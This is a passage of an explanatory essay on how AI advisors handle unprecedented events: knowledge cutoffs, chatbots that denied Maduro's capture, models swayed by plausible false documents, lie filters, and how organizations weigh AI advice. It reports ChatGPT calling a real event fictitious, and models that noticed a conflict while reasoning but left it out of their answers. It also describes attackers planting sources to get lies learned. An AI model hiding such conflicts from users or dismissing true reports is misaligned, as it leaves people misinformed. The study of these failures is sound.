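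Wang and colleagues traced eight questions in detail and described three kinds of error. Some agents trusted a specific but unofficial report over a newer official statement. For example, they expected India's space agency to launch a test flight earlier than its programme head had said it would. Agents also followed a public consensus that was wrong. They gave a 72–99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend, but it took $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. Finally, they applied correct evidence to the wrong case. When asked whether the US Mint would release a coin showing Donald Trump by mid-September, they relied on the slow production schedule of a gold coin and overlooked a $1 coin with a faster schedule.

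Over-strict base rates are not on this list, which suggests that they are not the main failure of newer agents. The evidence is weak, because eight questions could easily miss a common error and the two groups of reviewers chose their own categories. The agents also misused precedent in their mistake about the Trump coin, when they took one coin's schedule as a guide to another's.

One of the eight questions did involve an old pattern, and searching the news corrected the forecasts. The Bank of Korea had kept its interest rate unchanged for a long time. Without access to news, the models put the chance of another hold in July at 60–83%. Once they could read about a split vote at the bank, its governor's guidance and rising inflation, every model put it at 30% or less, and the bank raised the rate. Searching helped because the models had lacked the decisive facts, whereas the agent in the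 sanctions case had already found the decisive facts and still followed the pattern.

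## How models handle news that contradicts their training

An advisor can also fail at an earlier step than the agent in the sanctions case did, by not accepting that an event has happened. It may then produce a careful forecast about a situation that no longer exists.

An advisor built on a language model has little or no information about events after its *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training data end. To answer a question about a later event, it must recognize that it needs newer information, search for it and find the right pages. It must then weigh those pages against what seems plausible from its training. This last step is hardest when the event is unprecedented, because true reports of such events look most like mistakes or hoaxes.

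### Old training data

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September, so the model was at least two months out of date on its first day. Organizations that keep using older models fall further behind. Claude Opus 4.6's training data end in August 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

A single cutoff date can also give a false impression of what a model knows. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which their answers got sharply worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates, February 2023 and December 2024, so its knowledge of the months between them was patchy. OpenAI gave July 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's answers got worse from September 2023. The model itself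 gave its cutoff as September 2021 when the researchers asked, so asking an advisor for its own cutoff is a poor check.

Outdated knowledge is especially easy to miss when a question doesn't seem to be about news. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's training data probably ended. The model relied on older, less protective American standards and didn't warn that its information might be out of date.

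Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured how forecasts become less accurate as training data age. Their test, Daily Oracle, has 31,510 questions that a language model wrote from news articles published between 2020 and 2024. Over that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. Models could often recall the answers to early questions but had to predict the later ones, so these declines do not measure forecasting alone. In several models, the decline became steeper after the training cutoff. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 4% per year before its cutoff and 19% per year after it.

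Models were generally more accurate when given news articles published up to the day before the outcome, but their accuracy still declined over time. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with outdated articles than with none. Most models' accuracy declined even when they were given the article containing the answer, although it was then close to 90%. Dai and colleagues attribute this decline to outdated internal representations, which would mean that a model interprets articles less accurately when the world has changed since its training.

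Some of the fall occurred because Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. One model, Mixtral-8x7B, refused 14–28% of the questions when it had no articles. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller now.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that, hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise and said such claims probably came from misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

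WIRED said the wrong answers were expected, because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. CJR disagreed. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that the earlier answer was wrong because ChatGPT had not searched.

Chatbots don't search for every question, because searching is slow and expensive. AI companies use automated routing to decide when to search, and they don't disclose how it works. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted fewer resources to it. If the system did so because the event sounded unlikely, the event's lack of precedent helped prevent the search that would have confirmed it.

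CJR's explanation is plausible, but one retest can't establish it. OpenAI may have fixed this particular answer, as Marcus suspected when he tried the question a couple of hours after WIRED's test. Other evidence suggests that searching was not the only problem. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) describes a test, published on 5 January, in which Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all confirmed the capture. ChatGPT found news reports of it but treated them as speculative, and later called the event fictitious.

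In the same conversation, ChatGPT said that Donald Trump was not the sitting president. Republic World identifies the model as GPT-5.2 and gives its cutoff as 31 August 2025. Trump had been in office for seven months by then, so the cutoff can't explain the error. Perhaps the model's knowledge of 2025 was limited, as Claude Sonnet 4's was for part of its training period, or perhaps an older model produced the answer.

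The problem may have lasted beyond that week. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), published in April on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, contains a long argument with ChatGPT about Maduro, though a single conversation doesn't show how often this happened. Newer models have since learned about 2026 in training, so asking Claude Fable 5.1 about Maduro would mostly test what it learned in training. A fair repeat of WIRED's test would need an event from the last few days.

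Some initial doubt was reasonable, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose the United States had a 1 in 10,000 chance of capturing Maduro in any given week, and that people are 100 times as likely to ask about a capture if it has happened. A model that assumes only one week has passed since its cutoff should put the probability at about 1% after reading the question. But by January 2026, a model with a September 2024 cutoff had missed about 70 weeks. The chance of a capture in that time was about 0.7%, and the question should raise it to about 41%.

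Neither probability justifies a flat denial when a search takes seconds. If matching reports in several major newspapers are 1,000 times as likely when the event is real, finding them raises a 1% probability to 91% and a 41% probability to 99.9%. The model's starting assumption then hardly matters, provided it searches and weighs the reports properly.

### When a document contradicts what a model has learned

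Researchers study how models weigh new information against their training by giving them text that conflicts with their stored knowledge. *ClashEval* (2024) covers an earlier generation of models. When the text was right and the model's own answer was wrong, GPT-4o and Claude Opus both adopted the text's answer about 90% of the time. When the text was wrong and the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the text's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Claude Opus was therefore misled much less often than GPT-4o, but accepted corrections about as often. However, models may hold their wrong answers less firmly than their right ones, which would make the wrong answers easier to correct.

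Models are much more likely to accept text that contradicts their training when the text is convincing. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two older experiments. Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in a passage, and models kept the answer they learned in training 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues supplied fluent text arguing for a false answer, and models gave that answer 96% of the time.

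Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, ran a similar test on five more recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They chose 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote a plausible document supporting a wrong answer to each question. When given the document, the models chose its wrong answer more often than not, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so least. Across this test and two older sets of questions, only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict.

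The researchers also asked the models to use the false documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. Models objected to nearly all of the least plausible documents but to only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, whose errors an organization's staff are also least likely to catch. In the multiple-choice test, Gemini and the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek, often noted a conflict while reasoning but left it out of the answer, so a user who saw only the answer would not have known to check.

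Luo and colleagues used false documents, so their test doesn't measure how often models reject true ones. But the test suggests a problem for novel situations, since a true report of something unprecedented may seem less plausible than a forged report of something routine. An advisor that judges by plausibility alone could accept a fake notice of a small interest rate rise and reject a true report of a coup.

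*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a video of a real construction accident in which a steel bar impaled someone. A model classed the video as fake because it considered the accident "highly improbable". In another error, a model treated failed searches as evidence of fabrication, although English-language media may not have covered the incident. A failed search is strong evidence against an event that every major newspaper would report, such as the capture of a president, but weak evidence against an accident on a building site.

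A model that accepts a new fact still has to work out what else that fact changes. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) illustrates the difficulty by asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, the model must set aside its knowledge that Paris is in France but keep its knowledge that the tower is in Paris.

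Researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking premises about causes, then asked yes-or-no questions on which guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 90–100% when the premise agreed with what the models knew and 60–75% when it added something new. When the premise contradicted their knowledge, for example by stating that heavy rain makes deserts expand, accuracy fell to nearly 50%. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised accuracy to about 90% for added facts but barely helped with contradictions.

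These premises are stranger than most news, and a model may handle a well-documented event better than an absurd premise. But an advisor still needs this skill. After accepting that Maduro is gone, it must also revise its assumptions about who approves Venezuela's oil contracts, while keeping what it knows about the oil fields.

### Lies and true updates look alike

A model that accepted every surprising claim would be easy to deceive. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) tested this in small models that keep learning from a stream of true and false claims. When a model learned whatever it found surprising, it absorbed 99–100% of the lies about facts it already knew, because such lies are always surprising.

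Metales and Grabenheinrich then added a filter based on the original model's knowledge. For each claim, the filter calculates

gap = *s*(claim) − *s*(the model's own answer)

where *s* is the average negative log probability per token, a token being a word or part of a word. The filter holds back claims with a gap of at least 6, meaning that the model finds each token of the claim, on average, about 400 times less likely than those of its own answer. With this filter and no other check, the model absorbed only 24% of the lies about known facts. The cost was that the filter held back 30% of true claims about new subjects.

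The filter did worse with true news that changes a known fact. It held back 77% of the lies about known facts and 75% of the legitimate updates. A randomly chosen lie had a larger gap than a randomly chosen update 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The filter detects contradiction, and a real change contradicts the old fact as much as a lie does.

Such a filter reduces the number of claims an advisor accepts without raising the share that are true. Suppose an advisor receives 100 claims that contradict what it knows, of which 90 are lies and 10 are real changes. At the measured rates, about 21 lies and 2 or 3 real changes get through, so lies still make up about 89% of what remains. Whether it is acceptable to lose most of the real changes depends on where the claims come from. Discarding most contradictions may be sensible for anonymous messages, but for an official register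 of company directors, where most contradictions are real changes, it would mainly keep the advisor out of date.

Checking claims with another language model had a similar weakness. The table shows how often two such judges accepted each kind of claim.

| Claim | phi4 (14 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| True new fact, with a trusted source | 99% | 65% |
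| True new fact, without a source | 0% | 0% |
| True change to a known fact, with a trusted source | 30% | 40% |
| True change to a known fact, without a source | 4% | 1% |

phi4 accepted almost every sourced claim about a new subject but rejected 70% of sourced claims that changed something it knew. Its instructions stated that the source was correct. This resembles the Republic World test, in which ChatGPT had found the news reports and still doubted the capture.

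Metales and Grabenheinrich got better results by letting a claim skip both the filter and the judge if a trusted source said the same thing. In a test with a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time, the model learned 98% of the true updates when every one had a source, compared with 24% without the bypass. When only half of the claims had sources, it learned 62%.

The bypass depends on having reliable, current sources. When an attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, the system learned more lies than it would have with the judge alone. When sources were outdated, it failed to learn some true updates. These were small models that stored claims permanently, and a larger advisor that reads documents afresh for each question may judge better. But it would still have to choose when to trust a source over what it already knows, and an organization can make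 that choice easier by deciding in advance which sources are enough.

### Too much weight on recent news

An advisor that readily accepts news can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 150 forecasting questions with no news and with up to ten news snippets. The questions came from January to July 2025, with 25 in each of six fields. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

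| Field | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Overall accuracy slipped from 64% to 62% with the news, so the news did about as much harm as good. Differences between fields could partly reflect chance, since each question is worth 4 points of a model's score in its field. Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but these are hard to interpret because the prompt asked for a "confidence", which could mean confidence in the answer or the probability of a yes. This ambiguity may explain why GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news but had a Brier score of 0.40, worse than always answering 50%.

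In one example, the model had to predict whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, it correctly answered no, citing precedent and the obstacles to such a policy. It switched to yes after reading headlines that tariffs were "likely" to reach that level. The headlines were evidence that officials were considering an increase, but the question was whether it would take effect before the deadline.

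Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. The model correctly said no at first, then changed its answer to yes after reading about record highs and optimistic analysts. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias, but the model was only 54% confident in its new answer, and a wrong forecast near 50% is weak evidence of bad reasoning.

A search can also return news about the wrong subject. One model was asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, it correctly identified MATS as an academic programme that usually opened applications that month. When given search snippets that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, also abbreviated MATS, it changed its answer to no.

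GPT-5 handled the news snippets better than the other three models. Its accuracy rose or stayed the same in all six fields, and it answered 99 of the 150 questions correctly with news, up from 94 without. The other models' combined total fell from 288 correct answers out of 450 to 274. GPT-5's five extra correct answers could easily be luck, but the results give no reason to withhold news from a model that capable.

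## How an AI system's advice changes an organization's decision

An AI advisor's error does no damage until somebody acts on it. Before then, staff usually form their own view, combine it with the advice, and compare the result with the level of risk that would justify spending money or changing a plan. A manager then approves the decision and may have to answer for it. The error can shrink or grow at each step.

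### How staff combine advice with their own view

Researchers who study advice often describe the combining step as a weighted average:

decision estimate = *w* · advice + (1 − *w*) · own estimate

The weight *w* is 0 for people who ignore the advice and 1 for people who adopt it fully. Suppose a company's staff put the chance of a novel threat at 60%, the advisor's forecast is 5%, and *w* is 0.7. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60%, or 21.5%. If the company acts only on risks above 30%, it does nothing. If *w* were 0.5, the estimate would be 32.5% and the company would act, but any *w* above about 0.55 keeps the estimate below the threshold.

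The source of advice can affect how much weight people give it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Radiologists, by contrast, gave an AI system's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, according to the abstract of a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023).

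Giving the advisor's estimate a weight of 0.7 and the staff's a weight of 0.3 is often sensible. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, these weights are best when the staff's average squared error is 7/3 times the advisor's. The combined estimate then has an average squared error 30% smaller than the advisor's alone.

The danger comes from using the same weight in every case. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the true chance of an event is 5% in 95 routine cases and 60% in 5 novel ones. The advisor always answers 5%. The staff are nervous and answer 20% in routine cases, but they recognize the novel ones and answer 60%. The last column shows the average squared gap between the combined estimate and the true chance, which is the avoidable part of the Brier score.

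| Weight on the advisor | Estimate in routine cases | Estimate in novel cases | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% | 0.021 |
| 0.59 (the best constant weight) | 11% | 28% | 0.009 |
| 0.7 | 9.5% | 21.5% | 0.009 |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.015 |
| 1 in routine cases, 0 in novel ones | 5% | 60% | 0 |

An advisor can make an organization's decisions worse even while making its forecasts more accurate. The best constant weight cuts the penalty by more than half compared with the staff's own forecasts. But it gives the novel cases a forecast of 28%, which is below the threshold, so the company would ignore all five. Without advice, the staff would have made the right choice every time, because their 20% forecasts are below the threshold and their 60% forecasts are above it.

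This example favors the staff because it includes no false alarms. If they had also answered 60% in ten of the routine cases, only a third of their 15 alarms would be genuine, and the average chance of the event after an alarm would be about 23%. Ignoring the alarms would be correct, and the combined estimate of 21.5% would be close to the truth. With these numbers, a weight of 0.7 does harm only if more than about 45% of the staff's alarms are genuine. The bail judges' record suggests that an organization should check whether its staff's alarms are that reliable instead of assuming they are.

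### When staff know something the advisor does not

People could avoid the problem by giving the advisor less weight whenever they have important information that it lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tests whether they do. Participants in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products using an algorithm's predictions, and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to give the algorithm the same weight either way, a habit the researchers call naïve advice-weighting, so they followed it too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it was not. This raised their prediction error by 20–61%.

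Telling participants which features the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though they could not see how it used them. Discouraging them from averaging reduced error by 34%. They were instead to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for their private information.

The company in the example could use the second method. The advisor's 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, and the staff's 60% to odds of 3 to 2. To justify that change, the staff's private facts must be about 28 times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not. That is a demanding standard, but the company doesn't need to reach 60% to act. A ratio just over 8 would raise the estimate to 30%. Staff can debate whether an intercepted message or a resignation is that informative, which is more productive than debating how far to trust the software.

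Although forecasting demand for ordinary products is not a novel situation, the experiment isolates the condition that matters most in one. Novel situations are dangerous for an advisor when people on the spot know about a change that its data do not reflect. If people don't adjust how they weigh advice against their own knowledge in a simple task, where their private information is clearly relevant, there is little reason to expect them to do so automatically in a confusing one.

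Staff can tell an advisor built on a language model what they know, which they couldn't do with the algorithm in the experiment. This may remove the need to choose a weight, but only if the model uses the information properly, which the agent in the sanctions case failed to do. Staff who supply a fact and get nearly the same forecast back may wrongly conclude that the fact was unimportant.

### Advice also changes what people look for

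Advice can also change the staff's own estimate, which the weighted average treats as fixed. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants responded too little to AI predictions overall, partly because they were overconfident in their own information. Participants also put in less effort when the AI system was confident.

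The second finding matters more for novel situations. If the advisor confidently estimates 5%, staff may skip the phone calls and site visits that would have led them to 60%. If they stop looking and settle on 15%, giving the advisor's estimate a weight of only 0.3 produces a combined estimate of 12%. This can happen without anyone overruling a warning, since staff never found the evidence that would have prompted one.

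Agreement between an AI advisor and the people it advises can also mislead. The radiologists in the 2023 working paper did not account for the overlap between their own information and the AI system's. If a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and a shadow on the scan is nine times as likely when the disease is present, the shadow raises the chance to 50%. An AI flag based on the same shadow adds no information, but a doctor who treats it as separate evidence would arrive at 90%. Staff who have read the same industry history that shaped an advisor's training could make the same mistake by counting the advisor's agreement as independent evidence.

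Asking staff for their estimate before they see the advice would at least preserve their independent view. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) describes this order as common in high-stakes work, citing software that comments on an X-ray only after a doctor has read it. The paper adds that advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts the expert, but that resolving the contradiction takes time.

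An AI advisor can be designed to withhold advice that would probably not be worth the expert's time. It learns where a particular expert tends to be wrong and how readily that expert accepts correction. In tests that combined real data with simulated human behaviour, such advisors added more value than ones built only to be accurate. But the method needs a record of past decisions to learn when the human is the better judge. In a novel situation, that record may be as outdated as the data behind the advice itself, so the advisor could give advice when it should withhold it.

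### The case for following the advisor

Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that warning people against trusting advisors too much can do harm if they already trust them too little. Collins examines an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The workers could see how long each student studied and socialized and whether the student received educational support, but the researchers had left these facts out of the AI model.

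Workers without AI advice did better than workers with it on cases the model got wrong. Rastogi and colleagues saw this as evidence of anchoring, or staying too close to a starting number. Collins replies that the workers had good reason to follow the model, because the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate when it was actually about 60% accurate. On cases the model got right, the workers with advice did better. Every measure that made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

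In many other experiments, people would have done better to change the advice less. Collins reanalysed data from a study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which some participants could alter ten of a model's forecasts, and found that their changes made the forecasts less accurate. Collins also cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experimental studies, which found that people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks.

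This is strong evidence against a general instruction to trust advisors less, but like the older comparisons between people and formulas, it is weaker evidence about rare breaks. The student experiment is more relevant, since the workers had information the model lacked. To use that information well, they would have had to lower *w* for particular students, and none of the measures Rastogi and colleagues tried taught them to do that.

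### The same strategy for every company

The advice discussed so far has been a number, but organizations also ask what to do. In 2026 Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina tested how much such recommendations depend on the organization's circumstances. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the three researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model had to choose between two sides of a business dilemma, such as whether to pursue long-term or short-term growth, or whether to use technology to replace workers or assist them.

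The models usually favoured the same side, which suggests that they did not rely on the details of each case. In many cases they still favoured that side after the researchers reworded the question or asked for arguments on both sides. Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, describes the choices as almost uniform regardless of context. The researchers attribute this to training text in which words like "augmentation" have good associations and words like "commoditization" have bad ones. McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, offers the similar explanation that language models are sensitive to how often things appear in their training data.

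Uniform answers can be right. If long-term investment is better for nine companies in ten, a model that always recommends it will be right 90% of the time, and a model that varies its advice for bad reasons will do worse. Business dilemmas rarely have a known correct answer, so no one can tell from the uniformity alone how many companies would have received bad advice. Human consultants may also recommend whatever is in fashion, as Levina suggests by comparing the models to a newly graduated MBA or a junior consultant.

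The study is relevant to novel situations because it concerns whether advice changes with context. An advisor whose recommendation stays the same when the facts change will also miss a change that has no precedent. But the advice follows an idea's popularity rather than a record of what worked, and popularity can favour the new over the old. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly put AI first when asked for recommendations in several fields. A company that asks such a model where to invest might get advice that overrates a recent trend and gives too little weight to how earlier trends ended.

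### Finding a precedent and choosing the right one

Managers facing an unfamiliar problem often look for an analogy. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026), in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, give the example of a drone manufacturer that is thinking of charging by the flight hour instead of selling its drones. Rolls-Royce, which charges airlines for each hour a jet engine runs, is a better analogy than razors and blades, which may come to mind first. Rolls-Royce keeps the engine, bears the risk and earns money only when the customer uses it. A razor company sells a durable product and earns steady income afterwards, but that income comes from selling blades, while the drone maker would have to pay for maintenance and spare parts itself.

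The researchers tested who is better at making this kind of choice by giving 199 business students and eight language models two stories and a business problem. In one story, a doctor splits a beam of radiation into weaker beams that meet at a tumour. This story helped solve a problem about supplying a factory. The other story, about dolphins, illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived. It helped with a problem about judging a personnel programme. Each model tried each problem 16 times with a hint that one of the stories might help and 16 times without it, for a total of 512 responses.

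With the hint, about 9% of the students solved the factory problem and 37% solved the personnel problem. Models designed to reason step by step solved 60–100%. The students and the models also made different mistakes when choosing analogies. Without a hint, students said they had used a story only 20 times, and it was the right one 16 times, so their *precision* (the share of chosen analogies that fit) was 80%. They missed the right story 91 times, so their *recall* (the share of fitting analogies they used) was only 15%. With a hint, the models' recall was close to 100%, but many of them also applied the wrong story.

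The reasoning models made more persuasive errors. Some applied the radiation story to the personnel problem and recommended splitting the company's training programme into a separate one for each department, because the doctor had split one beam into several. The argument is coherent, but it does not account for the survivorship bias that caused the problem. A manager could find it harder to reject than a crude comparison.

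The results support a division of labour in which models suggest many analogies and people decide which one fits, but the case for it is weaker today than the study implies. The models included GPT-4 and o3-mini, which are now well behind the leading ones, and the best reasoning models already approached human precision when given a hint. The very low precision of most models without a hint is also weak evidence, because they hardly ever reported using a story. The hint itself may have contributed to errors by implying that the models were supposed to use a story.

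That last possibility is the most relevant to novel situations. Every problem in the study had a matching story, so the experiment did not test whether a person or model would recognize when no available precedent fit. But it shows what may happen when an executive asks, "What past case is this most like?" The question presupposes that such a case exists, and a model inclined to satisfy the request will probably supply one.

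### Following precedent in court

Law offers a more direct comparison, because courts have explicit rules about precedent. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The experiment varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken the same test resembled GPT-4o. According to Tech.co's *Study*, GPT-4o followed precedent in more than 90% of cases, and the students did so in about 85%.

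Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, including direct instructions to consider sympathy and a request to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but none worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that they had Claude write and then lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. They suspect that experienced judges depart from precedent for good reasons, and that a model unable to do so lacks something important.

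Another reading is that the model did the job properly. A defendant's appeal to a judge's sympathy may have no bearing on guilt, and many people would want a court to ignore it. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a later experiment in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

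These experiments are weak evidence about forecasting in novel situations. A legal precedent is partly a rule that courts are supposed to follow so that similar people are treated similarly, whereas a business precedent is only evidence about what will happen. The sympathetic details also did not indicate that circumstances had changed. A closer test would give a model an old ruling whose factual basis had disappeared and check whether it detected the change.

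In a 2026 lecture, Posner explained the results by arguing that AI models learn the "official story" of law from the reasons given in published opinions, without access to the pressures and motives behind them. His explanation is also useful outside law, because companies and ministries produce official stories too. Board minutes may record that a firm left a market because of falling demand, when the real reason was a quarrel between two directors. An advisor trained on those minutes would learn the wrong cause and could not detect when the real one no longer applied.

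### Precedent is easy to defend

Managers who give an advisor's opinion no weight may still follow it because they expect to be judged afterwards. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". An AI advisor can strengthen the incentive to act conventionally by giving managers a written forecast, consistent with precedent, that they can show to an inquiry.

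A small calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose an unnecessary precaution costs the company £3 million, and failing to prevent a real threat costs it £7 million more than the precaution would have. The company should act whenever the chance of the threat is above 3/(3 + 7), or 30%. Now suppose that a manager's blame normally matches these costs, but that colleagues forgive half of the blame for a missed threat if the advisor had also considered it unlikely. They also double the blame for an unnecessary precaution taken against advice. The manager's personal threshold becomes

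6 / (6 + 3.5) = 63%

A manager who fully believed the staff's 60% estimate would therefore still do nothing. Training people to weigh advice better would not solve this, because the problem is what happens to them after a mistake. The organization could reduce the problem by judging the decision on what staff knew and recorded at the time, including their own estimate and the reasons for it. Then someone who ignored a well-supported warning would also have to explain why.

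The incentive sometimes favours action. If an advisor recommends a costly precaution, a manager refuses, and disaster strikes, the written forecast becomes evidence against the manager. The incentive also protects organizations from managers who would gamble on an unfounded hunch. It becomes a problem when the advice rests on conditions that no longer hold, but everyone involved would still be safer following it.

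### When many organizations ask the same advisor

An advisor shared by several organizations can make each one more accurate while making it much more likely that they all fail together. For example, ten hospitals preparing for an unfamiliar disease might each have a 20% chance of missing the danger when they rely on their own judgment. If their errors are independent, two hospitals will miss it on average, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. If they all follow one advisor that has a 10% chance of missing it, the average number of failures falls to one, but the chance that all ten fail rises to 10%. In that case, none of them could take the others' patients.

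Human judgments are never fully independent either, since hospitals, for example, read the same journals and hire from the same universities. The contrast with AI advice is therefore smaller than it would be if people judged independently. Hiring different AI companies does not make the advice fully independent, because the seven models in the strategy study tended to make the same choices. Competing businesses face a further problem, since a strategy that works because few rivals have adopted it will lose much of its value if every rival's advisor recommends it.

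Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an advisor can reduce average performance. In their model, two employers take turns hiring from the same group of applicants. Each can rely on its own interviewer or on a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either interviewer. If both use the algorithm, the second employer takes the next name on the same list and repeats any error in it, whereas its own interviewer would have assessed the remaining applicants independently. They proved that, under some conditions, each employer does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet together they make worse hires than if both had used their interviewers.

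The result does not depend on a shock or change in the world, so it also applies to routine decisions. The proof shows that the loss is possible but does not show how often it happens. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would still be better for everyone.

Jon Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2022) that AI can help financial authorities and risk managers with much of their work but could also make the financial system less stable. Day-to-day supervision involves clear rules and plenty of data, but crises are rare. Each tends to arise from weaknesses that nobody was watching, so past data are a poor guide to the next one. If many banks use similar systems, they may also buy and sell the same assets at the same time and amplify price swings.

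A financial authority ought to provide an independent check on the banks. If it consults an advisor trained on much the same data as theirs, it may overlook the same danger, and the banks may take its silence as confirmation. Danielsson and colleagues base this concern on reasoning about how such systems would interact, not on an observed crisis that AI had caused. Institutions that rely on a similar past can make the same mistake even without AI advisors, as central banks did when they missed the inflation of 2021–22.

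### How leaders use history without AI

An AI advisor's use of precedent does harm only if it makes decisions worse than they would otherwise be, and leaders have often used precedent badly without AI. Sen and colleagues mention Kodak, which profited from selling cameras and film the way Gillette sold razors and blades, but mistakenly treated digital images as another kind of film. Blockbuster made a similar error when it treated Netflix's business as equivalent to its own DVD distribution.

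*Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, examines the American decisions of 1965 to escalate the war in Vietnam. Officials compared Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had preserved a non-communist South but had also provoked China into joining the war. Khong argued that this analogy helps explain why officials intervened and why they rejected the most aggressive options. George Ball, a senior diplomat, warned that the United States might repeat the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954, but colleagues dismissed the comparison. In Khong's account, policymakers tended to choose analogies for their surface similarities and to keep them even when others pointed out important differences.

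Khong also had to consider whether officials reasoned from these analogies or used them to justify decisions they had already made. The same doubt applies to organizations that consult AI, because a leader who has already chosen a course can ask an AI advisor for supporting precedents and will probably get some.

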